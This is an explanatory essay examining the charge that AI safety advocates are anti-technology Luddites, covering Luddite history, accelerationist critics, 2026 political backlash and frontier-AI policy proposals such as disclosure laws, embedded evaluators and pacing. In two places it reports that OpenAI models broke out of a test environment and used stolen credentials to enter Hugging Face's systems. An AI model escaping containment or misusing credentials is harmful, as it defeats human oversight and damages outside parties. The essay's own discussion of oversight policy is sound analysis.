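# The claim that AI safety advocates are anti-technology Luddites

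## What the accusation says and where it came from

AI safety advocates argue in public for research, rules or restraint to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. They range from the heads of AI companies to street protesters, and they disagree about a great deal. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, starts from the premise that there are many, not two. Critics often treat the advocates as a single camp. They call them Luddites, neo-Luddites or "doomers", and say they dislike technology and want to halt AI.

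The accusation combines three claims, any of which can be true of a person without the others. For example, an engineer who loves machines can draft a law that cripples an industry. The attitude claim is that advocates oppose technology as such, which can be tested against what they have built, funded and said about technologies in general. The aim claim is that they want to stop all AI, which can be checked against the bills, open letters and petitions they have endorsed. The effect claim is that their proposals would stop progress in practice, whatever they intend. That depends on what the rules would cover and how similar rules have affected research and investment.

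### The machine breakers

The historical Luddites were skilled textile workers, mostly in the English Midlands and North, who wrecked machinery between 1811 and 1817. Their leader, Ned Ludd, was a myth, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. In the legend, he was a knitter's apprentice who was told to "square his needles", meaning adjust his knitting frame, and flattened the mechanism with a hammer.

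The trouble began in Nottinghamshire among framework knitters, who made stockings for piece rates, usually on rented frames. Their main target was the wide frame, which produced flat cloth that could be made into cheap stockings with a seam up the back, called "cut-ups". These took less skill to make, so merchants could give the work to barely trained apprentices, and the knitters thought the stockings were shoddy. But they objected only to this use of the machine. Randall (2006) points out in *'Engines of Mischief'* that wide frames had long been used to make pantaloons without dispute. The knitters also believed the law was on their side, because a charter from Charles II allowed the destruction of frames making "spurious articles".

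The Luddites' conduct in 1811 looks a lot like a wage dispute. Early in the year, knitters in the village of Arnold pulled the jack-wires out of offending frames, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The merchants held firm, and on 11 March a crowd smashed fifty frames. Two weeks later a meeting of merchants recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings, and the attacks mostly ceased until the autumn. People at the time disagreed about why the knitters broke frames. In December the *Nottingham Review* reported that they did it because of the bad goods made on the frames, not because the frames were new, while the Duke of Newcastle blamed a new machine that let employers replace men with women.

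The modern insult fits the Yorkshire Luddites better. Croppers there finished woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, and the shearing frame mechanised their job. In a letter, someone writing in Ludd's name warned one owner that if he didn't pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames", at least 300 men would come and do it.

Historians still dispute the idea that the Luddites hated machines. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, denies that they were technophobes and doesn't think machinery was their main problem. In his account, war had closed export markets and bad harvests had raised food prices, and the frames were a target within reach. He notes that the movement died down once the government lifted the trade restrictions, food prices eased, some employers made concessions, and spies and soldiers moved against it. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*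 cites the historian Eric Hobsbawm, who found no particular hostility to machines that did not leave workers worse off. Randall calls the picture of blind hostility a product of Victorian industrial triumphalism, but he also says that resistance to labour-saving technology was the one thing all the regional outbreaks had in common.

The Luddites' attacks could be selective and still be violent. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, counted 151 reported incidents in the two main phases of the Midlands disturbances. Just under a quarter were something other than frame-breaking, and half of those were arson. Much of the violence was carefully aimed, but some crowds broke frames indiscriminately and robbed the owners. The government sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry into Nottinghamshire, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital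 crime, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. Roberts criticizes earlier historians for inferring moderate tactics from limited aims. A movement can do a lot of damage in pursuing a narrow aim, so the claim about AI safety advocates' aims and the claim about their effects need separate evidence.

Very little of this history survives in the modern word. Maynard (2023), in *Afraid you'll lose your job to ChatGPT?*, describes two everyday uses: a Luddite is someone who can't work the technology, or someone who ignorantly refuses it. The word has meant "opponent of technological progress" for so long that Binfield is too strict in regarding any use outside its historical setting as a display of ignorance. But a critic who uses it should know whether they mean the historical sense, a skilled worker fighting a particular use of a machine, or the modern one, an opponent of technology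 itself.

Some people fit the modern sense of "Luddite" and say so openly. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes toward a "Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in 1990, and New York has a Luddite Club of young people who carry flip phones and avoid screens. Maynard distinguishes them from technologists who want new inventions handled with more care, whom critics also call Luddites.

### The Luddite Award

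In December 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, applied the accusation to AI in an unusually explicit form. It used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2015) introduced that year's nominees with a sketch of Ned Ludd, whom it took for a real Englishman. It wrote that his supposed heirs, the neo-Luddites, no longer carry sledgehammers but spread "bad ideas", and it attributed to them a sweeping attitude, the desire for a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

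The ten nominees included "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that had restricted red-light cameras and licence-plate readers, governments that had protected taxi drivers from ride-sharing, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels. ITIF saw each of them as standing in the way of some innovation, but a paper company defending its sales and a physicist worried about human extinction have no attitude to technology in common.

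Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark answered within three days, while the vote was still open. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Tegmark is an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) began by identifying the supposed Luddites. Thousands of AI researchers had signed two open letters, one for research on keeping AI beneficial and one against offensive autonomous weapons. ITIF had named Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Musk had landed a rocket only days before. By implication, the label also covered Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, pioneers of computing and control theory who had both warned about machines that surpass people. Russell and Tegmark wrote that if such men were Luddites, "the word has lost its meaning".

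This counts against the attitude claim but not the effect claim, since a pioneer can be wrong about policy. Russell and Tegmark had other arguments against the effect claim. They said that bans on biological and chemical weapons had not stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing. In response to ITIF's fear that talk of danger would dry up funding, they said that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified, including a billion-dollar commitment to the newly founded OpenAI, with Musk among the backers. They considered an accident the bigger threat to funding, because a failure of control on the scale of the stock market's "Flash Crash" could shake public confidence and slow the field down.

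Investment might have risen faster without the warnings, so its rise doesn't prove that they did no harm. But ITIF had predicted that the warnings would discourage investment, and some people worried about AI had helped fund its development at OpenAI.

Russell and Tegmark said their movement's goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". That was a fair account of the movement in 2015, but its demands later changed. In March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter, signed by Russell and Musk, that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Any assessment of the claim about the movement's aims therefore has to specify which year's demands it is judging.

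The AI alarmists won the award with 27 percent of a month-long public vote among ten nominees, in which anyone could choose to take part. In ITIF's announcement of the result, its president, Robert Atkinson, asked whether Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were personally Luddites and answered, "No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology and said hardly anyone had invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. He argued that frightening scenarios alarm policymakers and the public, which erodes support for research and adoption.

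With that, Atkinson dropped the claim about advocates' attitudes to technology, at least for the two most famous people in the category, and replaced it with a claim about their effects, though ITIF still gave them the award. The claim about effects is more serious because it could be true even if every advocate loved technology. It is also a prediction about funding and adoption, and calling someone a Luddite is not evidence for it.

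### Accelerationists, decels and doomers

Atkinson had said in the same statement that society ought to be accelerating AI. Six years later, in 2022, a movement with that as its central belief began among pseudonymous Twitter accounts. Its name, effective accelerationism (e/acc), plays on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Two writers calling themselves Beff Jezos and Bayeslord wrote the founding text, "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets". *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

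The "Notes" argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing free energy and using it. Life does this well and intelligence does it better, so the "Notes" conclude that people should help the process along by building more intelligence, biological or not. The "Notes" do little to defend the large step from what physics favours to what people ought to do. To readers who accept that step, though, caution about AI is resistance to the direction of the universe rather than a judgement about risk. "Decel", short for decelerationist, became a favourite accelerationist name for people who resist.

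Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Jezos and Bayeslord among its patron saints. Andreessen describes a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life" that has gone by names including "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and de-growth. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. Still, the list is a nearly pure example of the attitude claim, because it treats a worry about one technology as hostility to all of them. The manifesto also makes an effect claim, that slowing AI down causes deaths.

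"Doomer" is older than either text. In the 2000s, people used it for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. In arguments about AI, it first meant someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility, and critics have since extended it to almost anyone who wants AI regulated. A doomer in that first sense can still like nearly every other technology, so "doomer" and "Luddite" are separate charges even when the same critic makes both.

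Critics aren't alone in blurring these two disputes. In 2024 the *Guardian* ran a long feature on "neo-luddites" that grouped Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting advanced AI, with people whose quarrel was over work and pay. The dispute over work and pay is close to the Luddites' own in 1811, and some of the people pursuing it have reclaimed the name. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, appeared in July 2026 on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), as the episode is titled, presents AI as a tool that bosses use against their workers. When the investor David Friedberg used "Luddite" in 2026, he too was talking about fears for jobs. His argument about jobs, right or wrong, has no bearing on whether an AI could escape human control.

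### The September 2026 backlash

The charge entered national politics in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic in a thread of posts that drew 173 million views and led to weeks of news coverage of AI risk. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also endorsed "pacing", which means slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve without stopping their training.

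President Donald Trump responded on 14 September in posts that ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quoted. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World" a "HOAX" and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant it as a jab at their business sense, but the question is awkward for anyone who thinks the warnings come from people who dislike technology, because the people he was attacking ran the AI laboratories.

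*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), an Axios report that used "doomers" as its own word for Trump's targets, traced the theme to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a host with Friedberg of the *All-In* podcast, had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", tied to the coming election and to the threat from open-source AI. ITIF's accusation against its 2015 winners was different, because Atkinson thought that sincere people were doing harm. The 2026 accusation is that the fear is manufactured. That is a claim about honesty and money, and a person's attitude to technology doesn't settle whether it is true of them.

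In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts pushing this message. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, and attacking METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All nine had been around for some time, and each spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the loudest accounts belonged to the White House, to *All-In*, to industry-linked political groups such as Leading the Future, and to Andreessen's firm, which funds some of that political work.

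Johnston says the "psyop" charge fits the accusers as well as their targets. His data support part of that, showing that people with a stake in unregulated AI posted a great deal, and when they did so. The data can't show what share of all criticism came from such people, because he searched for the attacks and then looked at who made them. A simultaneous spike in posts is also weak evidence of coordination, since independent critics would have reacted to the biggest AI story of the year in the week it broke. He reports heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by a few on the left who regard the safety fears as industry hype.

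Johnston is also a party to the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) introduced as "a new AI safety organization". The group lists Model Republic, the newsletter that carried his analysis, among its initiatives. OpenAI has subpoenaed the group, and Johnston discussed the company's subpoenas against its nonprofit critics on *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a podcast from Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute. He grants that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the message about AI risk, and that they deserve scepticism. The posts he counted are public, so a critic who distrusts his categories can re-sort them.

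## Do safety advocates oppose technology as such?

Someone who opposes technology as such should dislike many technologies besides AI. This would show in their opinions on nuclear power or genetic engineering, their choice of career, and the things they build and use. Unpopular opinions are the most informative. Almost everyone likes bicycles, so liking them proves little, but someone who defends nuclear power to an audience that distrusts it is probably sincere.

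Some people who warn about AI do oppose technology as such. In *Against the Machine* (2025), the English writer Paul Kingsnorth rejects modern technological society as a whole and regards AI as its latest stage. But he came to the subject from environmentalism, and he has little to do with the researchers and nonprofits that critics usually mean by "doomers".

### What Yudkowsky likes

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a better test of whether dislike of technology lies behind the demand for a halt, because he wants some of the most drastic restrictions. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) described growing up enthusiastic about technology. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle argued against forecasts that the Earth was running out of resources and against fears of nuclear power. Yudkowsky came away believing that the good guys were scientists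 and engineers, who had produced every rise in living standards since the Dark Ages, and the bad guys were the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination, steam engines and anaesthetics in childbirth. He had no patience for anyone in the middle either, and wondered what good a committee to oversee fire would have done.

By 2008 he was worried about AI, but he still thought the child had been mostly right about who the bad guys were. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. A reader objected in the comments that the estimate leaves out the quack remedies nobody submits because a regulator exists, which is a serious gap. Marc Andreessen made much the same argument about delaying AI fifteen years later.

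AI wasn't Yudkowsky's first exception. In the comments under the essay, he said he had noticed the danger of nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule, and then of engineered plagues. He had not thought nuclear weapons or robotic weapons were likely to kill everyone. His exceptions were technologies he thought might cause extinction. A critic could call them a growing list of excuses for alarm, but someone looking for reasons to fear technology would hardly have left out nuclear weapons.

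His career also supports this. In 2000 he founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. The essay is his own account of himself, but he wrote it seven years before ITIF gave AI alarmists its Luddite Award, so he was probably not defending himself against that label.

The more recent evidence comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In *Are you anti-technology?* they answer no. They champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. They also think industrialisation left the world better off, even though London's coal smoke gave many people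 lung cancer. They expect some of these opinions to be unpopular with their own readers. Because they were defending themselves, they had a reason to sound enthusiastic about technology, but people who only wanted to look respectable would probably not have chosen to champion cryonics.

### The people who build it

Russell and Tegmark answered ITIF in 2015 by pointing to the careers of the people it was insulting. By 2026 they could have named many more people. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that opens with the hope that AI will help create "a dramatically better future". The signatories say their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could improve faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. They add that society might need more time for security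 measures and oversight, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" when AI itself is doing the development. As Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down later, with someone neutral checking that everybody else does too.

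The statement had 1,171 signatures on the version of 29 July and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), along with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Among those who added comments, Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with immense benefits and risks, and said the world should take the time to do it right. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition a "deadly race" that the world has to coordinate to slow down.

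These people are very unlikely to dislike technology, or even AI. But they chose to sign, and their number doesn't show how many colleagues refused. People who hate AI rarely take jobs at AI companies, so the list was bound to contain few Luddites. Many signatories also have a financial interest in how governments regulate their employers. Their signatures show that a person can build frontier models and also want a way to slow their development. They are much weaker evidence about advocates outside the companies, such as the protest group PauseAI, which says that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists.

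A survey would be better evidence than a petition, because the people running it choose whom to ask. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. In the previous round, in 2023, Grace and colleagues had found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So plenty of AI researchers are both hopeful and worried. But most of the respondents don't specialise in safety, and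 the questions were about AI, so the results don't show what safety researchers as a group think of nuclear power or gene editing.

### Choosing what to speed up

Many advocates have a worked-out view about which technologies to speed up and which to delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk to a wide audience, named this idea "differential technological development" in 2002. He reasoned that people may be unable to prevent a dangerous invention forever but can often influence the order in which inventions arrive. An engineered virus, for example, is far less dangerous if a broad vaccine already exists. He concluded that society should speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. Applied to AI, this means developing methods for controlling powerful systems before building those systems.

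Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a more enthusiastic version of this view in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. In an essay called "My techno-optimism" he agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it was very harmful. He differed from the accelerationists in wanting people to build technologies that help defenders rather than attackers: better vaccines and air filtering against pandemics, more secure software, and tools that help readers judge what they see online. He called this defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He was also wary of any safety plan that would put one company or government in charge of AI, which puts him at odds with some safety advocates too.

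Both positions are harder to apply when the same technology helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds security flaws in software helps people fix it and helps people break into it, and nobody can reliably predict who will benefit more. Someone could also abuse these positions by claiming to love technology in general while finding a special reason to oppose each new invention, and that person would in effect be a Luddite. So it matters that Buterin, Yudkowsky and Soares name particular technologies they want more of, including some that are risky and new.

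AI safety advocates are selective about technology, as were the historical Luddites, who objected to particular uses of a machine. An advocate who welcomes AI for drug discovery but wants to prevent superintelligence is making a similar kind of distinction, though for different reasons and without smashing machines.

### Why AI might be an exception

In *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why someone who likes nearly all technology might treat superintelligence differently. They would let customers decide whether to use a dangerous invention if it endangers only those who volunteer and understand the dangers. Harming bystanders is harder to justify because they never agreed to the risk, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it can sometimes be worth it, as they think it was when coal smoke sickened Londoners and industry raised everyone's standard of living. The builders of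 superintelligence, however, would be gambling with the whole human species, and Yudkowsky and Soares call their odds of winning "awful" because the field is so immature.

The coal example needs more support than they give it. Coal did great harm and great good, but London survived to learn from its mistake. Once people understood what the smoke was doing, Parliament could pass clean air laws, and later generations kept the wealth. A superintelligence might do far more good than coal ever did, which might seem to justify a larger harm, but after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the error or enjoy the benefits.

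Most people would accept some version of the points about volunteers and coal. They disagree about how far the danger extends and how likely it is, and the argument depends on both. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be a poor reason to give up new medicines. If an accident were very likely but could kill only a few thousand people, AI would belong in the same category as dams and chemical plants, which governments regulate and industry keeps building.

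So people can accept the argument and still want different policies. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and he wants a halt. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander's published estimates of the chance of extinction from AI run from one in five to one in three. But Alexander does not want a ban, at least according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Ayn Rand's voice. In it, Rand complains that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

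### The history of false alarms

Critics object that people keep raising such alarms about new inventions. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, calls the current alarm a mixture of "eschatological hysteria and Luddism". In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker put robots and artificial intelligence at the end of a long list of fears that began with overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war. Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about extinction, says in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* that nearly every generation has expected to be the last.

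The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, supports the objection with past predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most respected scholars of international relations, wrote that a nuclear world war was coming and that he didn't believe anything could prevent it. The Cold War then ended with almost no fighting. Mueller thinks that alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and finally to AI. He adds that today's alarmists are cleverer than Morgenthau, because someone who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade can claim to have been 90 percent right if everyone survives.

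This is a good reason to distrust one's own sense of doom, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. No one would survive to record that a prediction of human extinction had come true, so the record can contain only failures. Predictions of smaller catastrophes are a fairer sample because people would have survived to record the correct ones, and Mueller is right that many of these predictions also failed. But his examples are mostly wars and weapons, and Harper accepts that some Cold War fears were responses to real threats. Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial arguing that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If such restraint explains why the feared nuclear war never happened, then predictions of it failed partly because people took them seriously.

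The history of mistaken alarms about technology also does not show that safety advocates oppose technology as such. Someone could be as wrong about AI as earlier alarmists were about other inventions and still like all other technology. Yudkowsky raised the objection from history himself in the 2008 essay, complaining that people who lecture others about the risks of technology ignore inventions that once caused worry and turned out well.

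Pinker and Alexander spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about whether AI is different. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates reward zingers, and called most extinction scenarios "preposterous". He also wrote that he and Alexander "agree on almost everything", so he was evidently not accusing Alexander of hating progress. His first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit from animals to people to machines. He described any intelligent system as a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, which can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

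Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument requires only that this trend continue past the human level. He cited studies that find a general factor of ability in rats, primates and birds, and pointed out that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He also sharply criticized Pinker's record. In 2022, when GPT-3 failed at sums like two trophies plus one, Pinker had doubted that larger models would fix the problem. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the time Alexander wrote, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

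Alexander has the stronger argument about whether models will keep improving, and Pinker has repeatedly been wrong on that question. The trend is less relevant to Pinker's point about experiments, because a very capable system might still need to do slow work in the physical world before it could threaten anyone, and higher test scores cannot show how much of that work it would need.

### The opposite accusation

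Other critics think that safety advocates love technology far too much. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a family of overlapping ideologies they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their account, people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of extinction share a dream of a superhuman future and disagree mainly about how to reach it safely. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built limited systems for defined tasks. Their description fits Yudkowsky quite well, and "Luddite" doesn't, because he set out to build superintelligence and still champions cryonics and enhanced human minds.

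Another version of the claim is that the advocates' warnings help sell AI. The argument is that a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and therefore worth a huge investment. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), uses the term "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar case, noting that companies issue these warnings while raising capital on a historic scale. Seymour also regards the danger itself as a fantasy, because a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. But AI models can be dangerous whether or not they have goals. In July 2026, as Nolan reported, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of another company,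 Hugging Face.

Alexander has two good replies to the idea that the warnings are a corporate trick. First, many of the people giving them have no company to promote, or left one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Second, some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing with Yudkowsky and others the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in tech.

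This refutes the claim that executives invented the fear to sell products, but it doesn't affect Seymour's main point. He already grants that the warnings are sincere, and a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement.

As descriptions of someone's attitude to technology in general, "Luddite" is incompatible with "utopian" or "salesman", because someone who longs for superintelligence, or wants investors to pay for it, does not oppose technology as such. Critics sometimes combine the charges anyway. Pitcher follows his remark about Luddism by saying that the industry spreads scare stories because they bring in investment. He can consistently hold both opinions if the Luddites are the frightened public and the salesmen are the executives frightening them. A salesman can also support rules that would hold back progress, for instance because the rules would burden smaller rivals more.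 But a critic cannot consistently call Amodei himself both a Luddite in this general sense and a huckster for AI.

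## Would limits on frontier AI stop progress?

Many AI safety advocates ask for limits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, rather than a halt. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that many advocates, including his own company, had so far concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effect on jobs. He wrote that these measures were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. A critic can fairly conclude that advocates will ask for more when they can, and within months Amodei did, so the stricter proposals need checking too. The main kinds of limit, from mildest to strictest, are disclosure, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, pacing, and a pause if a model fails its tests.

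### Disclosure

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Anthropic endorsed, is the leading American disclosure law. AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how few companies the law reaches. It covers developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

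Nothing in SB 53 lets the state block a training run or a release. Its strongest provision requires large developers to follow their own plans, so a company that promised to withhold a dangerous model and then released it would break the law. The fine could not exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The law also orders plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers more computing power if the legislature funds it, and people who wanted to stop AI would be unlikely to include such a provision.

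*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the year after the law passed, AI made "striking advances" in fields from mathematics to coding, and New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. This is an easy test of whether limits stop progress, because such a light law could hardly have slowed anyone much. But even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accepts this kind of limit. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

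### Tests and outside evaluators

Tests and audits restrict a company only if someone can act on a bad result, and in California nobody can yet. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that the state's newer laws create a class of approved auditors but don't require developers to hire one, and that no law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests, annual audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

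Newsom's position has since changed considerably. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory standards and for independent testing both during training and before release. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are only recommendations, but a law based on them could stop a particular project.

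Outside evaluators working inside a company have no such power by themselves, and training can continue while they work. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 to check whether companies keep their promises, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would have continuing access much like an employee's, and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that METR had started work under these terms and would publish its risk assessments.

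The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, is looser. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should set up four layers of control, including an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the company's safety controls work. An auditor could do that in periodic visits, without the daily access that Amodei wants. The accord is voluntary, though it allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*,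 noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump had endorsed outside checks on frontier models, so a demand for such checks is poor evidence that someone wants to stop AI.

### Pacing, and pausing after a failed test

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time needed to make each model safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

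Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

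*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

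According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but government or licensed testers could block their internal training as well as their releases. A company could not further train or deploy a model that had become more capable without matching gains in safety. A speed limit would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

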